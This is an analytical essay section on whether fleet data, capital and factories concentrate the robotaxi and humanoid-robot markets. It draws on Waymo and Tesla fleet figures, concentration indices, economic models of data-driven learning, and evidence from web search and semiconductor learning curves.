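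The claim that leads don't carry over to new jobs is easier to test. Researchers could give the same general model to a company with thousands of packing robots and to a newcomer, set both a job that neither has done, such as wiring a control panel, and count the hours of new data each needs to reach 99% success. If Paxton is right, both should need about the same amount. If the packing company needs only a tenth as much, its fleet data is useful beyond packing, and the sceptics are wrong on the point that matters most for concentration.

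## The case that capital, factories and operations decide the market

Musk's guess that Tesla would take 99% of the robotaxi market rested on cheap cars and large factories. That reasoning points to a third view, that a few companies may well come to dominate because of their money, factories, depots, maps and permits rather than their data. If Waymo published every recording its cars have made and a newcomer used them to train equally good software, the newcomer would still have no cars, nowhere to charge them and no permission to carry passengers. If those are the real obstacles, sharing data would do little to reduce market concentration.

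Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* comes close to this view. Operators like Waymo keep the whole fare, and about 60% of it is left after the costs of the ride itself. But they have to finance vehicles that cost $50,000 to $175,000 each and launch city by city. Sacra also describes how Uber could do well without driving software of its own. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and has since signed more than 25 partnerships with self-driving companies. It can offer them customers, since its platform handles about 300 million rides a week, compared with roughly half a million for Waymo.

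### What it costs to run the cars

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, cites an estimate of $98,000 to $115,000 for each newer van, including Waymo's sensors, about half the cost of the older Jaguars. At that price, the 16,000 more cars needed to reach 20,000 would cost about $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion.

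That is about a third of the $5 billion that Waymo borrowed in September 2026. Investors reportedly value the company at $126 billion, according to PulseAugur's *Waymo leads AI robotaxi market with 500K weekly rides*. Few start-ups could raise that much, but Amazon, Tesla and Uber could. The price of the cars explains why the market might have only a handful of firms, but not why it would have only one.

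Running the cars is also expensive. Hubbard (2026) analyzed Waymo's filings with the state regulator in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and 47.9% of those miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% the previous quarter. Its remote staff helped cars 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides. The rate of help per mile stayed flat, so the cars need about as much help on empty miles as on paid ones.

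These costs can favor the larger firm in a city. A company with many riders is more likely to find the next one nearby, so its cars travel less between fares than a small rival's. This advantage doesn't depend on learning, and it doesn't carry over to the next city. But a firm can't get it just by adding cars. Waymo's California mileage rose 18% that quarter while its rides fell 3%, and one explanation Hubbard suggests is that the fleet had grown faster than demand.

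A newcomer can also get much of what it lacks from contractors. Sacra lists companies such as Moove and Avis that finance, maintain and operate fleets for others, and Moove's revenue was running at $400 million a year by June 2025. If any newcomer can rent a depot and hire people to clean the cars, operations are a weak barrier to entry. But each company needs its own permits, and a safety record helps it get them.

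### Factories, in China and Texas

Waymo doesn't build cars. Production of the Jaguar it uses ended in December 2024, and it has turned to Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. Herger reports that Waymo expected to have imported 5,100 Zeekr vehicles by the end of 2026. The US government bans Chinese cars with connected or autonomous software and puts a 127.5% tariff on those without it. Waymo leads the American market, but its growth depends partly on a Chinese factory and US trade policy, and more driving data wouldn't remove either dependence. Hyundai says it will make tens of thousands of cars for Waymo, which would help, although few have appeared so far.

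Tesla has recently used its own factories to expand its robotaxi fleet quickly. On 28 May 2026 it had 42 robotaxis on the Texas register of automated vehicles, against Waymo's 577, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). By 17 November Tesla had 1,507 and Waymo had 1,321, according to *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. About half of Tesla's were Cybercabs, two-seat cars it designed as robotaxis. Tesla also plans to build a plant near Berlin that could make up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029.

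Tesla can probably build Cybercabs faster than it can put them to work. Hale (2026) notes in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 cars registered by 26 November, though some of the others may have been running unnoticed.

The Texas numbers are also awkward for the third view. Tesla has had large factories for years, and it had the materials and money to build thousands of robotaxis well before 2026. It had 42 in Texas that May because its software wasn't ready to drive many cars without a human. Factories seem to decide how fast a fleet grows once the software is good enough, but they don't decide which company gets the software to that point.

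### The companies that gave up

General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business of its subsidiary Cruise in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM said that expanding the service would take too much time and money in an increasingly competitive market. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint venture, Argo AI, two years earlier.

Supporters of the third view can point out that Cruise had plenty of driving data, including some from driverless cars, and closed when its owner, GM, no longer wanted to fund it. But Cruise had also lost its California driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Better software might have prevented the dragging, and GM might then have kept funding Cruise. GM also had factories, engineers and access to capital, so Cruise is at least as good an example of how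 little those can achieve on their own.

### Measuring the American market

Waymo is by far the largest American operator. Its fleet grew from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to 2,500 that November, according to S&P Global (2025), and by September 2026 it served 15 cities. Waymo (2025) counted 15 million rides in 2025, an average of about 290,000 a week, and the weekly figure has since passed half a million. About two thirds of the fleet is in three cities, with more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). Herger's extrapolation to 4 million rides a month is too high, since Waymo gave about that many in California in a whole quarter.

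Tesla doesn't publish comparable ride counts. Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reports that Tesla started in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, runs a large service in Dallas, and expanded to Orlando and Tampa in the summer of 2026. Amazon's Zoox is smaller. Avride and Nuro are software companies that work with Uber. Avride had 317 vehicles on the Texas register in May and Nuro had 47, according to Estrada's *Tesla Trails Waymo and Uber in Texas Robotaxi Registrations*.

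Miles driven are a better measure of business than registrations, though still a rough one. Lambert compared weekly totals of 3.90 million driverless miles for Waymo and 558,000 for Tesla. Waymo therefore has 87.5% of their combined miles and Tesla 12.5%, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 87.5² + 12.5², or about 7,800. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800.

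The result depends heavily on the place and the measure. *Waymo and Lyft now have the same market share in San Francisco* (Donnelly, 2025) gives shares of all ride-hailing, including human drivers, for trips within Waymo's San Francisco service area.

| Market | Shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles, United States, 2026 | Waymo 87%, Tesla 13% | 7,800 |
| Driverless miles, Austin, 2026 | Tesla 52%, Waymo 48% | 5,000 |
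| Registered robotaxis, Texas, May 2026 | Waymo 59%, Avride 32%, Nuro 5%, Tesla 4% | 4,500 |
| Registered robotaxis, Texas, November 2026 | Tesla 53%, Waymo 47% | 5,000 |
| Ride-hailing in Waymo's San Francisco zone, August 2023 | Uber 66%, Lyft 34% | 5,500 |
| Ride-hailing in Waymo's San Francisco zone, end of 2024 | Uber 55%, Lyft 22%, Waymo 22% | 4,000 |

All of these figures are approximate. The mileage rows compare Waymo's spring average with one good week for Tesla in October, and they leave out Zoox. The November row for Texas leaves out Avride and Nuro. If both still had their May fleets in November, the index would be about 4,000.

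In Texas, Tesla went from last of the four operators to first in under six months, yet the index hardly moved. AutoSpies' *Tesla Overtakes Waymo In Texas Robotaxi Fleet Size* (2026) reports that Tesla first passed Waymo on 10 November, by 1,302 vehicles to 1,297. Waymo regained the lead within days and then lost it again. With three lead changes in two weeks, the market is a poor example of winner-take-most, even with a high index score.

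The San Francisco rows are more surprising because they show that Waymo's arrival made ride-hailing there less concentrated. Waymo took customers from a market that two companies had shared. The same cars could therefore be a reason to worry about a robotaxi monopoly and a source of new competition for Uber.

### Which market is Waymo in?

Waymo gives most of the driverless rides in the United States but a modest share of all rides booked by app. The data firm YipitData estimated that Waymo took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix in June 2026. Business Insider published the estimate, which Darth Sahara (2026) relayed in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* on the Russian technology site iXBT. If Uber and Lyft split the other 85% in San Francisco in the same ratio as at the end of 2024, the concentration index there would be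 about 4,500.

The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025) gave Waymo a much higher share, 27% of San Francisco's market, again from YipitData. The investment firm BOND used the same estimate in a chart whose title limits it to Waymo's operating zone, and explained that it comes from the emailed receipts of a panel of American users. A commenter at Platform Aeronaut recalculated the 2025 shares for the wider cities and got 20.5% in San Francisco but only 2.5% in Los Angeles. Waymo's zones have grown since then, so the fall from 27% to 15% doesn't show that it lost riders, because the 15% may just be a share of a larger area.

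Competition authorities usually decide whether two services belong in one market by asking whether customers would substitute one for the other. Robotaxis and human drivers are in the same market if a company that owned every robotaxi could not profitably raise fares by 5% because too many passengers would switch to human drivers. Nobody has run that test on robotaxis, and the indirect evidence conflicts. Los Angeles drivers for Uber and Lyft have worked less and earned less since Waymo arrived, according to an analysis by the data firm Gridwise, described in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). This is consistent with Waymo taking their passengers, although other things could have reduced their work over the same period.

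YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) points the other way. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell 13.8% among riders who had adopted Waymo and 13.2% among riders in the same cities who never had. The Waymo users took more rides overall, so many of their Waymo trips may have added to their Uber trips rather than replaced them. But the sample included only 268 Waymo users, and they were already unusually heavy users. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* argues that Waymo attracts riders with the experience, such as a private car and no driver who might cancel or expect a tip. Some passengers may therefore already treat Waymo as a separate product from Uber.

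It can also be unclear which company's market share a ride should count toward. Passengers in Austin and Atlanta book Waymo's cars through Uber, so the same trip adds to Waymo's share of driving and Uber's share of bookings.

For now, the wider market seems better for judging Waymo's power over prices, because a passenger who finds its fare too high can still get a human driver. That could change if driverless rides become much cheaper, because human drivers would then leave and a company with 87% of driverless miles would have close to that share of the whole market.

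### China and humanoids

National borders divide the market further. The main Chinese operators are Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide. New Market Pitch's *Is Tesla losing the robotaxi race today?* calls Baidu the closest challenger to Waymo in scale. But the American ban on Chinese driving software keeps Baidu from competing with Waymo in San Francisco, however good its data is.

Humanoid robots are even harder to measure as one market. A university that buys a humanoid for research and a factory that wants one to move crates are hardly choosing between the same products, so a maker's share of total shipments is a poor measure of its power over either buyer. There is no market yet for the general-purpose home robot that Jang expects in 2027.

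Humanoid makers have plenty of capital. Venture investors put nearly $12 billion into them in the first eleven months of 2026, more than double the previous full-year record, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*. Oana Jinga, a co-founder of the warehouse-robot company Dexory, told Lichtenberg that the makers she has met are building "robot gyms" and paying for other unusual ways to record movement. Dexory sells data, so Jinga has reason to call it scarce. Still, the makers wouldn't be spending so much on goggles and gloves to record movement if capital were their main obstacle.

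Her co-founder Andrei Danescu is closer to the third view. He says a demonstration is easy, and the real test is whether a robot has worked at a hundred locations for a year or two. Passing that test takes installers, spare parts and technicians as well as a good policy.

### Late entrants with money

If capital and operations decide the market, a rich company that starts late should catch up about as fast as it can buy cars and open depots. If fleet data decides it, the company should be able to get cars on time but still need a human in each one.

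Zoox's monthly users roughly doubled between January and June 2026, and its share of users across the three apps that the analytics firm Apptopia compared rose from 15% to a quarter. Apptopia links the growth to Zoox's expansion in late March, when it quadrupled its San Francisco service area. This fits the view that capital, factories and operations decide the market, but the figures count app users, not rides, and a company that starts small can double quickly.

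The next, larger test is Uber's plan to put at least 20,000 cars on the road with Lucid, which makes the cars, and Nuro, which supplies the software. Gil (2026) reports in *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* that the service was due to open in the San Francisco Bay Area in late 2026 and in Houston by mid-2027. The plan is as big as Waymo's. It starts from a far smaller driverless fleet, but Uber already has the customers.

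Nuro has tested its own vehicles for years, so it already has data, and its success would not prove that data is unimportant. The reasons for any delay will be more informative than the delay itself. If Lucid can't deliver enough cars or a city withholds a permit, the third view gains support. If thousands of finished cars sit idle because Nuro's software can't yet drive in Houston without a human, then Waymo leads in something Uber couldn't quickly buy.

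## When a data lead becomes permanent: what economic models show

Even if Waymo leads in something that Uber can't quickly buy, Uber and Nuro could try to catch up by selling rides at a loss for a while, collecting the miles and improving the software. Whether they would earn back the losses depends on how much they would learn, how soon, and how hard Waymo fought back. Economists have built several models of this kind of contest. The models show what has to be true for a data lead to last, but they can't predict the winner because they don't use measurements from robots or cars.

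### Two firms and one formula

Hagiu and Wright's model (*RAND Journal of Economics*, 2023; open draft, 2020) has an incumbent (I) and an entrant (E) that compete on price for the same customers in each period. Firm i's product is worth s_i + f_i(N_i) to every customer. The standalone value, s_i, doesn't depend on data (a roomier car, for example). N_i is the number of past periods in which the firm made the sales, and f_i(N_i) is the value of what it learned from them. After a certain number of such periods, more data adds nothing.

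All customers have the same tastes, so in each period one firm makes every sale. The firms care about later periods too, but less. The discount factor δ is today's value of a dollar that arrives one period from now. If firm i won every period from now on, the average value of its learning, with earlier periods weighted more heavily, would be

L_i = (1 − δ) × [f_i(N_i) + δ f_i(N_i + 1) + δ² f_i(N_i + 2) + …]

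The incumbent's data advantage is the difference between the two averages, Δ = L_I − L_E. The entrant wins if its standalone advantage is at least that large:

s_E − s_I ≥ Δ

The firm that wins the first period also wins every later one, because each round of sales shifts Δ further in its favor. Its lead is therefore permanent in this model, but it may not be the firm that started with more data.

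### Four entrants against the same incumbent

An example with invented numbers shows how much the entrant's learning curve matters. Suppose δ is 0.9, and the incumbent has learned everything it can, which makes each of its rides worth $10 more. The entrant starts with no data. A gain that arrives after k periods of sales is worth 0.9^k of its full value, so an entrant that gains $6, $3 and $1 after its first, second and third periods has L_E = 6 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.81 + 1 × 0.729 = 8.56. The incumbent's advantage is 10 − 8.56 = 1.44.

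| What the entrant gains from its own sales | Value once fully learned | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| $6, $3 and $1 after successive periods | $10 | 1.44 |
| $1 a period for ten periods | $10 | 4.14 |
| Nothing until period ten, then $10 at once | $10 | 6.51 |
| $3 a period for five periods | $15 | −1.06 |

The incumbent has the same data in all four cases. Its data gives it about the same advantage over the first entrant as a slightly nicer car would. The third entrant needs a product that is $6.51 better before learning to win. The fourth entrant wins with no data, and would win even if its car were a dollar worse, because it learns quickly and ends up with a better product.

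People who expect one or two winners in self-driving mostly assume the third row, where software is worth little until it can operate without a human. Sceptics who think a rival can get most of the benefit from a modest amount of data assume the first. Jang expects newcomers to train on better and broader data than their predecessors did, which is close to the fourth. All of them could accept the formula, since their disagreement is about f.

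The result also depends on how much firms value future profits. With a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9, Δ for the fourth entrant rises from −1.06 to 1.93, and the entrant no longer wins unless its standalone product is better. With a factor of 0.99, the second entrant's handicap falls from $4.14 to $0.53. An entrant may therefore lose because its investors want their money back soon.

### Selling below cost to get data

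In this model a sale brings in both revenue and data, so a firm may accept a loss on a ride to get the data. Suppose two identical newcomers have no data, and one period of sales gives a firm all the useful data, which is worth $1 a ride. The winner can then charge $1 above cost in every later period, and those later profits are worth $9 today. Competing for the lead, both firms will offer their first rides at $9 below cost. The winner makes no profit overall, because its early losses equal the value of its later profits.

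The fourth entrant in the table has to take losses for several periods to gain its lead. If its car is otherwise as good as the incumbent's, it must sell at $10 below cost in the first period to make up for its lack of data, then at $7, $4 and $1 below cost in the next three. It charges $2 above cost in the fifth period and $5 above from then on. In present value, the gains exceed the losses by $10.57 per customer. Hagiu and Wright assume that everyone knows both firms' learning curves, but an actual start-up would have to convince investors after four periods of losses that the profits were about to begin.

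Even a firm that is going to lose may price below cost. If the first entrant had a standalone advantage of $1, less than the $1.44 it needs to win, it would still offer rides at $4.59 below cost, because a single period of sales would put it far enough up its curve to win from then on. The incumbent has to beat that offer, so it earns $4.41 a ride instead of the $9 it could earn against a rival selling at cost.

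Low prices are therefore weak evidence that a company is trying to drive out a rival. Antitrust economists try to distinguish between the part of a price cut that learning makes profitable and the part that is profitable only if the rival leaves, but this is hard to do from a company's accounts.

### Why the outcome is efficient, and when it isn't

Hagiu and Wright prove that the winning firm is also the one that creates the most total value over time, even though customers in their model consider only today's offer and ignore how their ride will improve the software. The firm that expects to gain the most from learning can afford the deepest discount, which leads customers to choose as if they cared about the future. In a related model, where experience lowers costs or raises demand, Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov also find that this kind of competition wastes little (*How Efficient is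 Dynamic Competition?*, 2017).

The result holds only if firms can adjust their prices. If both products had to be free, customers would choose whichever is better today, and a firm whose product learns quickly but starts out worse could not win them over. The result also generally fails if the competition has a known end date.

When a product improves while customers are using it, as a robot with regular updates does, each customer has to guess how many other people will choose it, because their data will improve it. If everyone expects everyone else to choose the incumbent, customers judge the entrant as though it were one period behind. The first entrant in the table would then need an advantage of $1.44, compared with $0.49 if customers settled on whichever product was best for them. The incumbent then wins too often because of customers' expectations rather than the data itself.

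An efficient outcome also may not be good for customers. They get only as much value as the losing firm could have offered them, and the winner keeps the rest. As the winner learns more, the loser has less reason to offer discounts, so customers can end up worse off even as the product improves. Using the same model, Hagiu and Wright find that forced data sharing helps customers in some cases and hurts them in others.

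Three of the model's assumptions fit robots and cars badly. The first is that firms have no fixed costs, so the loser can wait indefinitely for another chance, and its presence keeps the winner's price down. A robotaxi company that loses its customers still has to pay for depots, engineers and remote staff, and its owner may stop funding it, as General Motors did with Cruise. *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) adds fixed costs that a firm can avoid by leaving the market to a model of learning, and finds that predatory pricing can then arise. Hagiu and Wright suggest that a loser might cover its fixed costs from other markets, which is plausible for Amazon's Zoox but much less so for a start-up with one product.

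The model also leaves out harm to bystanders. When companies offer discounts to gather more data, they put more immature cars on public roads, and neither the company nor the passenger bears the full loss if a car hits a cyclist. Even if the right company wins by Hagiu and Wright's standard, companies could still deploy their cars too early.

The third assumption, that one firm makes every sale in a period, matters most to whether a lead becomes permanent, because it means a follower never learns anything. In practice, Waymo and Tesla are both collecting driverless miles, though at very different rates.

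### Followers that keep selling

In Cabral and Riordan's model, buyers arrive one after another, each with their own preference between two firms, and each sale lowers the seller's costs. Because their preferences differ, the leader may still lose the next buyer. Cabral and Riordan define increasing dominance as the case where the leading firm is more likely than its rival to make the next sale. In a stronger version, increasing increasing dominance, the leader's chances rise as its lead grows.

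Both versions hold if the firms are very impatient or very patient. For levels of patience in between, Cabral and Riordan construct examples in which neither holds, using firms that finish learning after two sales. They also find that when the stronger version holds, learning makes the firms worse off, although society gains. Hagiu and Wright find that learning makes the winner better off when two firms have the same learning curve and the same experience but differ in standalone value, because learning then widens the gap between their products.

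A leader with better odds on every sale may still lose its advantage. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, explain that the lead in this kind of model eventually disappears because costs can fall only so far. Once the leader's costs are close to the minimum, another thousand sales hardly reduce them, while the same number of sales would reduce the follower's costs a lot. As long as the follower keeps selling, its costs reach the minimum too, and the two firms then compete on equal terms.

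### Leads that keep growing

Prüfer and Schottmüller's own model gives almost the opposite answer. Two firms take turns investing in quality, and a firm's share of customers depends on the quality gap G between them. Firm 1 has a share of (1 + G)/2, so it has the whole market once G reaches 1. Raising quality by x costs

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is the firm's market share in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to innovate and α measures how much customer data helps. A firm with the whole market avoids the second term entirely. A firm with no customers pays all of it.

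A small lead lowers the leader's costs, so it invests more than its rival, which widens the lead and lowers its costs further. Both firms keep some customers throughout only if the starting gap between them falls within a range shorter than 2/(1 + α/2γ)^(T/2), where T is the number of periods left. If α is 0.4 and γ is 1, this range covers at most 6.5% of the gaps at which the firms could start out sharing the market when T is 30, and 0.4% when T is 60. Almost any initial difference eventually gives one firm the whole market, which economists call tipping.

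Innovation then largely stops. The loser knows that the leader could match any improvement more cheaply, so it gives up, and the leader has no reason to spend money on innovating for customers it already has. Its data now serves mainly to keep others out. An equally capable newcomer would need more than half the market immediately after its first investment to have any chance of winning. Hiring the leader's engineers wouldn't be enough, because the leader would keep the data.

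In an early version of their paper, Prüfer and Schottmüller listed self-driving cars, search engines and maps among the markets it covered. But two of their assumptions fit search better than self-driving cars. They assume that prices are fixed, as they are for a free service with advertising, so an entrant can't use discounts to get data. They also assume that quality has no upper limit, and acknowledge that with a limit, the follower would catch up much as it does in the learning-curve models.

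Quality has a limit for a machine with one job. A packing robot can't pack more than 100% of its boxes correctly, and passengers will probably stop paying extra for safety well before a car reaches zero crashes. But a general-purpose robot always has another task to learn. This suggests that permanent leads are more likely in general-purpose robots than in box packing or even driving, provided that data from old tasks makes new ones easier to learn.

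Prüfer and Schottmüller base a theory of how dominance spreads on the same condition. They call two markets connected if customer data from one lowers the cost of innovating in the other. A firm that is dominant enough in the first market will enter the second if entry isn't too expensive, and it could then move on to a third. They call this a domino effect. It would apply to Tesla if driving data helped humanoids work indoors. Foundation's Sankaet Pathak doubts that it does, saying that Tesla's data is confined to roads.

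### Diminishing returns and data that ages

Prüfer and Schottmüller simply assume that data makes quality cheaper. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, start from what data does, which is to improve predictions. A firm has to guess the best way to make its product, and a worse guess gives a worse product. In the simplest version,

expected quality = Ā − 1/Ω − σ²

where Ā is the quality of a product made with perfect foresight, σ² is randomness that no amount of data can predict, and Ω is the precision of the firm's forecast. Doubling Ω from 1 to 2 raises quality by 0.5. Doubling it from 10 to 20 raises quality by 0.05, and all the data in the world could then add only another 0.05.

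A small firm can nevertheless face increasing returns. Its data flywheel turns slowly while the product is poor, then speeds up until diminishing returns set in. Farboodi and Veldkamp show that an entrant may have to lose money before it can make a profit, and compare this with Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion before it became profitable. They expect such a market to have many firms stuck at a small size, some large firms and few in between, which would make it concentrated but not a monopoly.

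The firms' data also goes out of date, because the best way to make the product keeps changing. The share of Ω that a firm loses each period is 1 − 1/(ρ² + σ_θ²Ω), where ρ and σ_θ² describe how persistent and how large the changes are. With values taken from US productivity (ρ = 0.98 and σ_θ² = 0.0026), a firm with Ω of 100 loses 18% of it in a period and a firm with Ω of 400 loses half. The leader therefore has to collect far more new data than a follower to keep its Ω constant.

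Self-driving may be an exception, if recordings of dust storms and skidding cars stay useful for years. A bigger weakness for judging concentration is that every firm in the model is too small to affect prices. Farboodi and Veldkamp can show that data stops adding much, but not whether a large firm would use its lead to keep others out. They too find that the market is efficient unless data use harms others, in which case firms produce too much data. The harm they model is taking customers from rivals, but a similar argument would apply to crashes.

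### Whether the follower can get data elsewhere

In most of these models, a follower gets its data mainly from its own customers. In *Competing Bandits* (2020), for example, firms learn from the users they attract, and a firm gives worse service while it experiments. Competition magnifies this disadvantage, so the firm with less data can lose most of its users before its experiments improve its service. Having an incumbent is good for innovation and welfare in that model, but it also makes entry harder.

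*Equilibrium Characterization for Data Acquisition Games* (2019) instead models firms that can buy additional data. In every equilibrium, the gap between them narrows on average, and so does the gap in market share. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, firms can also buy data, and a new firm that does so grows faster. If a robot maker can buy or commission recordings nearly as useful as the leader's, the models that end in permanent dominance don't describe its market well.

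Within-user learning can also tie customers to a supplier, and Hagiu and Wright find that the same Δ determines which supplier wins each customer. But the winner earns less than it would from across-user learning, because customers foresee that rivals will find it harder to win them away later, so they want a better price at the start.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar relationship between a model developer and a company that builds a product on its model. The company learns how to adapt the model by using it, so the developer may charge a low fee at first and earn the money back once switching has become expensive. This strategy works less well if the company can apply what it has learned to a rival's model. A robot maker that builds on Skild's software would be in a similar position, and could protect itself by keeping its own recordings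 and tests in a form that another supplier's model could use.

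## What earlier data leads and learning curves did to competition

Web search comes closer than most industries to the conditions in Prüfer and Schottmüller's tipping model. The service is free, each click shows which result a user preferred, and Google has about 90% of the world market. Data can explain that share only if it improves the results and better results attract users. Researchers have measured both effects.

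### Rare searches

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. Jens Prüfer, who co-wrote the tipping model, is also a co-author of this paper. In April 2020, Cliqz answered the same 5,000 queries using twelve different amounts of its past click data, from 0.1% to all of it, without changing its algorithm. Several hundred people then rated results for a sample of the queries without knowing which search engine had produced them.

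For popular queries, Cliqz's results stopped improving at about 20% of its data and were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. Users typed each rare query only about once a week, but together these queries made up 74% of the traffic.

This supports part of the case for concentration, since rare driving failures also matter mainly when taken together. But the experiment can't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google with more data, because Google also had its own algorithm and web index. Cliqz announced shortly afterwards that it was closing.

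Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated the benefit of more data to a larger follower, Microsoft's Bing. They tracked 43,991 search terms for a year, all of which Bing had no record of from the year before. As searches for a term accumulated, Bing's ranking improved and users clicked the top result more often, by very roughly half a percentage point each time the number of searches doubled. By this estimate, Google's data would raise Bing's average click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. The researchers call this part speculative because it needs strong assumptions.

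The two studies can be reconciled because Bing and Cliqz had very different amounts of data. Bing has about 11% of American desktop search, so it would have to double only about three times to match Google, whereas Cliqz had almost no data on most of the queries people typed. A follower may therefore need enough data to get past the steep part of the learning curve, but not as much as the leader has. How well a self-driving car company like Nuro can compete depends largely on whether it has passed that part of the curve, as Bing has, or is still short of data, as Cliqz was.

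### Why better results moved few users

Allcott and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom mainly used Google. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2% switched to Bing. They offered another group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. A third of those who switched kept using Bing after the paid period ended, and most of them said it was better than they had expected.

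A browser extension reversed the order of the results on each page for some of the people trying Bing. These users rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

The researchers then simulated the whole feedback loop, in which users who move to Bing supply data that improves its results and attracts more users. This feedback added only about 1% to the original shift. Giving Bing all of Google's click data left Google's share at 88.9%, while correcting users' beliefs about Bing's quality reduced it to 79.7%. The data flywheel in search was therefore very weak, and Google gained much more because most people had never properly tried Bing.

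Customers of robots and self-driving cars probably care more about quality than search users do. A poor search result wastes a few seconds, while a car that still needs a human in it is a different and much more expensive product. Factory managers can also test two robots side by side and count the dropped boxes. Once several companies can run robotaxis without drivers, passengers are more like Google's users, because they can learn almost nothing about crash rates from a pleasant ride. They may keep using the first app they tried.

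### More history or more products

Amazon uses data on a huge number of products to forecast how many of each it will sell. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between adding more products to that data (N) and adding more time periods for each product (T). In theory, forecast errors should shrink in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√T, so four times as much history would halve the second term.

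Amazon's forecasts improved with a longer sales history for each product, but the number of products made essentially no difference. So a smaller shop that had sold the same toaster for as long as Amazon would not have been at a disadvantage just because Amazon also sold millions of other things.

If the same were true of robots, experience of one job would help mainly with that job, and a company with a thousand different jobs would have little advantage over a specialist. This is close to Paxton's view, and it would weaken the case for Skild's plan to pool data across customers. But the comparison is loose, because toaster sales are little help in predicting novel sales, while a robot that has learned to pick up mugs has probably learned something about picking up jars. Experiments on robots are better evidence than sales forecasts.

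### Learning curves in chip factories

Factories have a much longer record of learning from experience than websites do. Economists usually describe it with a learning curve, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past output doubles. The cost of the Qth unit is

C(Q) = C₁ × Q^(−b)

where C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b sets how fast cost falls. With a learning rate of 20%, each doubling multiplies cost by 0.8, so b is about 0.32. If the first robot costs $100,000 to build, the second costs $80,000, the fourth $64,000 and the thousandth about $10,800.

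On such a curve, a firm that has built 8,000 robots is three doublings ahead of one that has built 1,000, so its costs are 0.8³, or 51%, of its rival's. This assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader.

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) tested that assumption on seven generations of memory chips, using each firm's quarterly shipments from 1974 to 1992. A factory might throw away 90% of its output as faulty early in a chip's life, but with practice this could fall below 10%. The learning rate averaged about 20%. A firm learned roughly three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by a rival, whether the rival was in the same country or abroad.

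In the robot example, suppose each firm learns 0.3 times as much from each of the other's robots as from one of its own. The leader then has the equivalent of 8,300 robots' experience and the follower has 3,400. The leader's costs are 75% of the follower's instead of 51%. That is still a serious advantage, but a cheaper design or lower wages could overcome it.

Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of chips usually did little for the next, helping noticeably in only two of the seven cases they tested. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven firms entered and five left. The memory market did eventually become concentrated, but the three companies that came to dominate it, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, were not the early leaders. Neither they nor their predecessors had made the first two generations of chips.

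A newer study is less encouraging for latecomers. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) used data from 2004 to 2019 on foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. They estimate a similar learning rate, about 22%, but find that experience with one technology does help a foundry with others. They also find large spillovers between countries, which they suspect come from licensing, joint research, and customers and suppliers who work with several foundries. These spillovers depend on firms' willingness to share. In their history of the industry, no country outside the United States built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, which firms can refuse to supply.

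A change of robot hardware or software could be like a new generation of chips. If a company replaces its cameras or moves to a new kind of policy, some of its old experience may stop being useful, which gives rivals a good opening to enter. The leader can delay that opening by keeping its old recordings in a form that the next policy can learn from, which a 1970s chip factory couldn't do.

### What factories forget

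Firms can also lose experience. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner, where the labor needed for each aircraft rose again after output slowed in the 1970s. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 39% of its accumulated experience each year.

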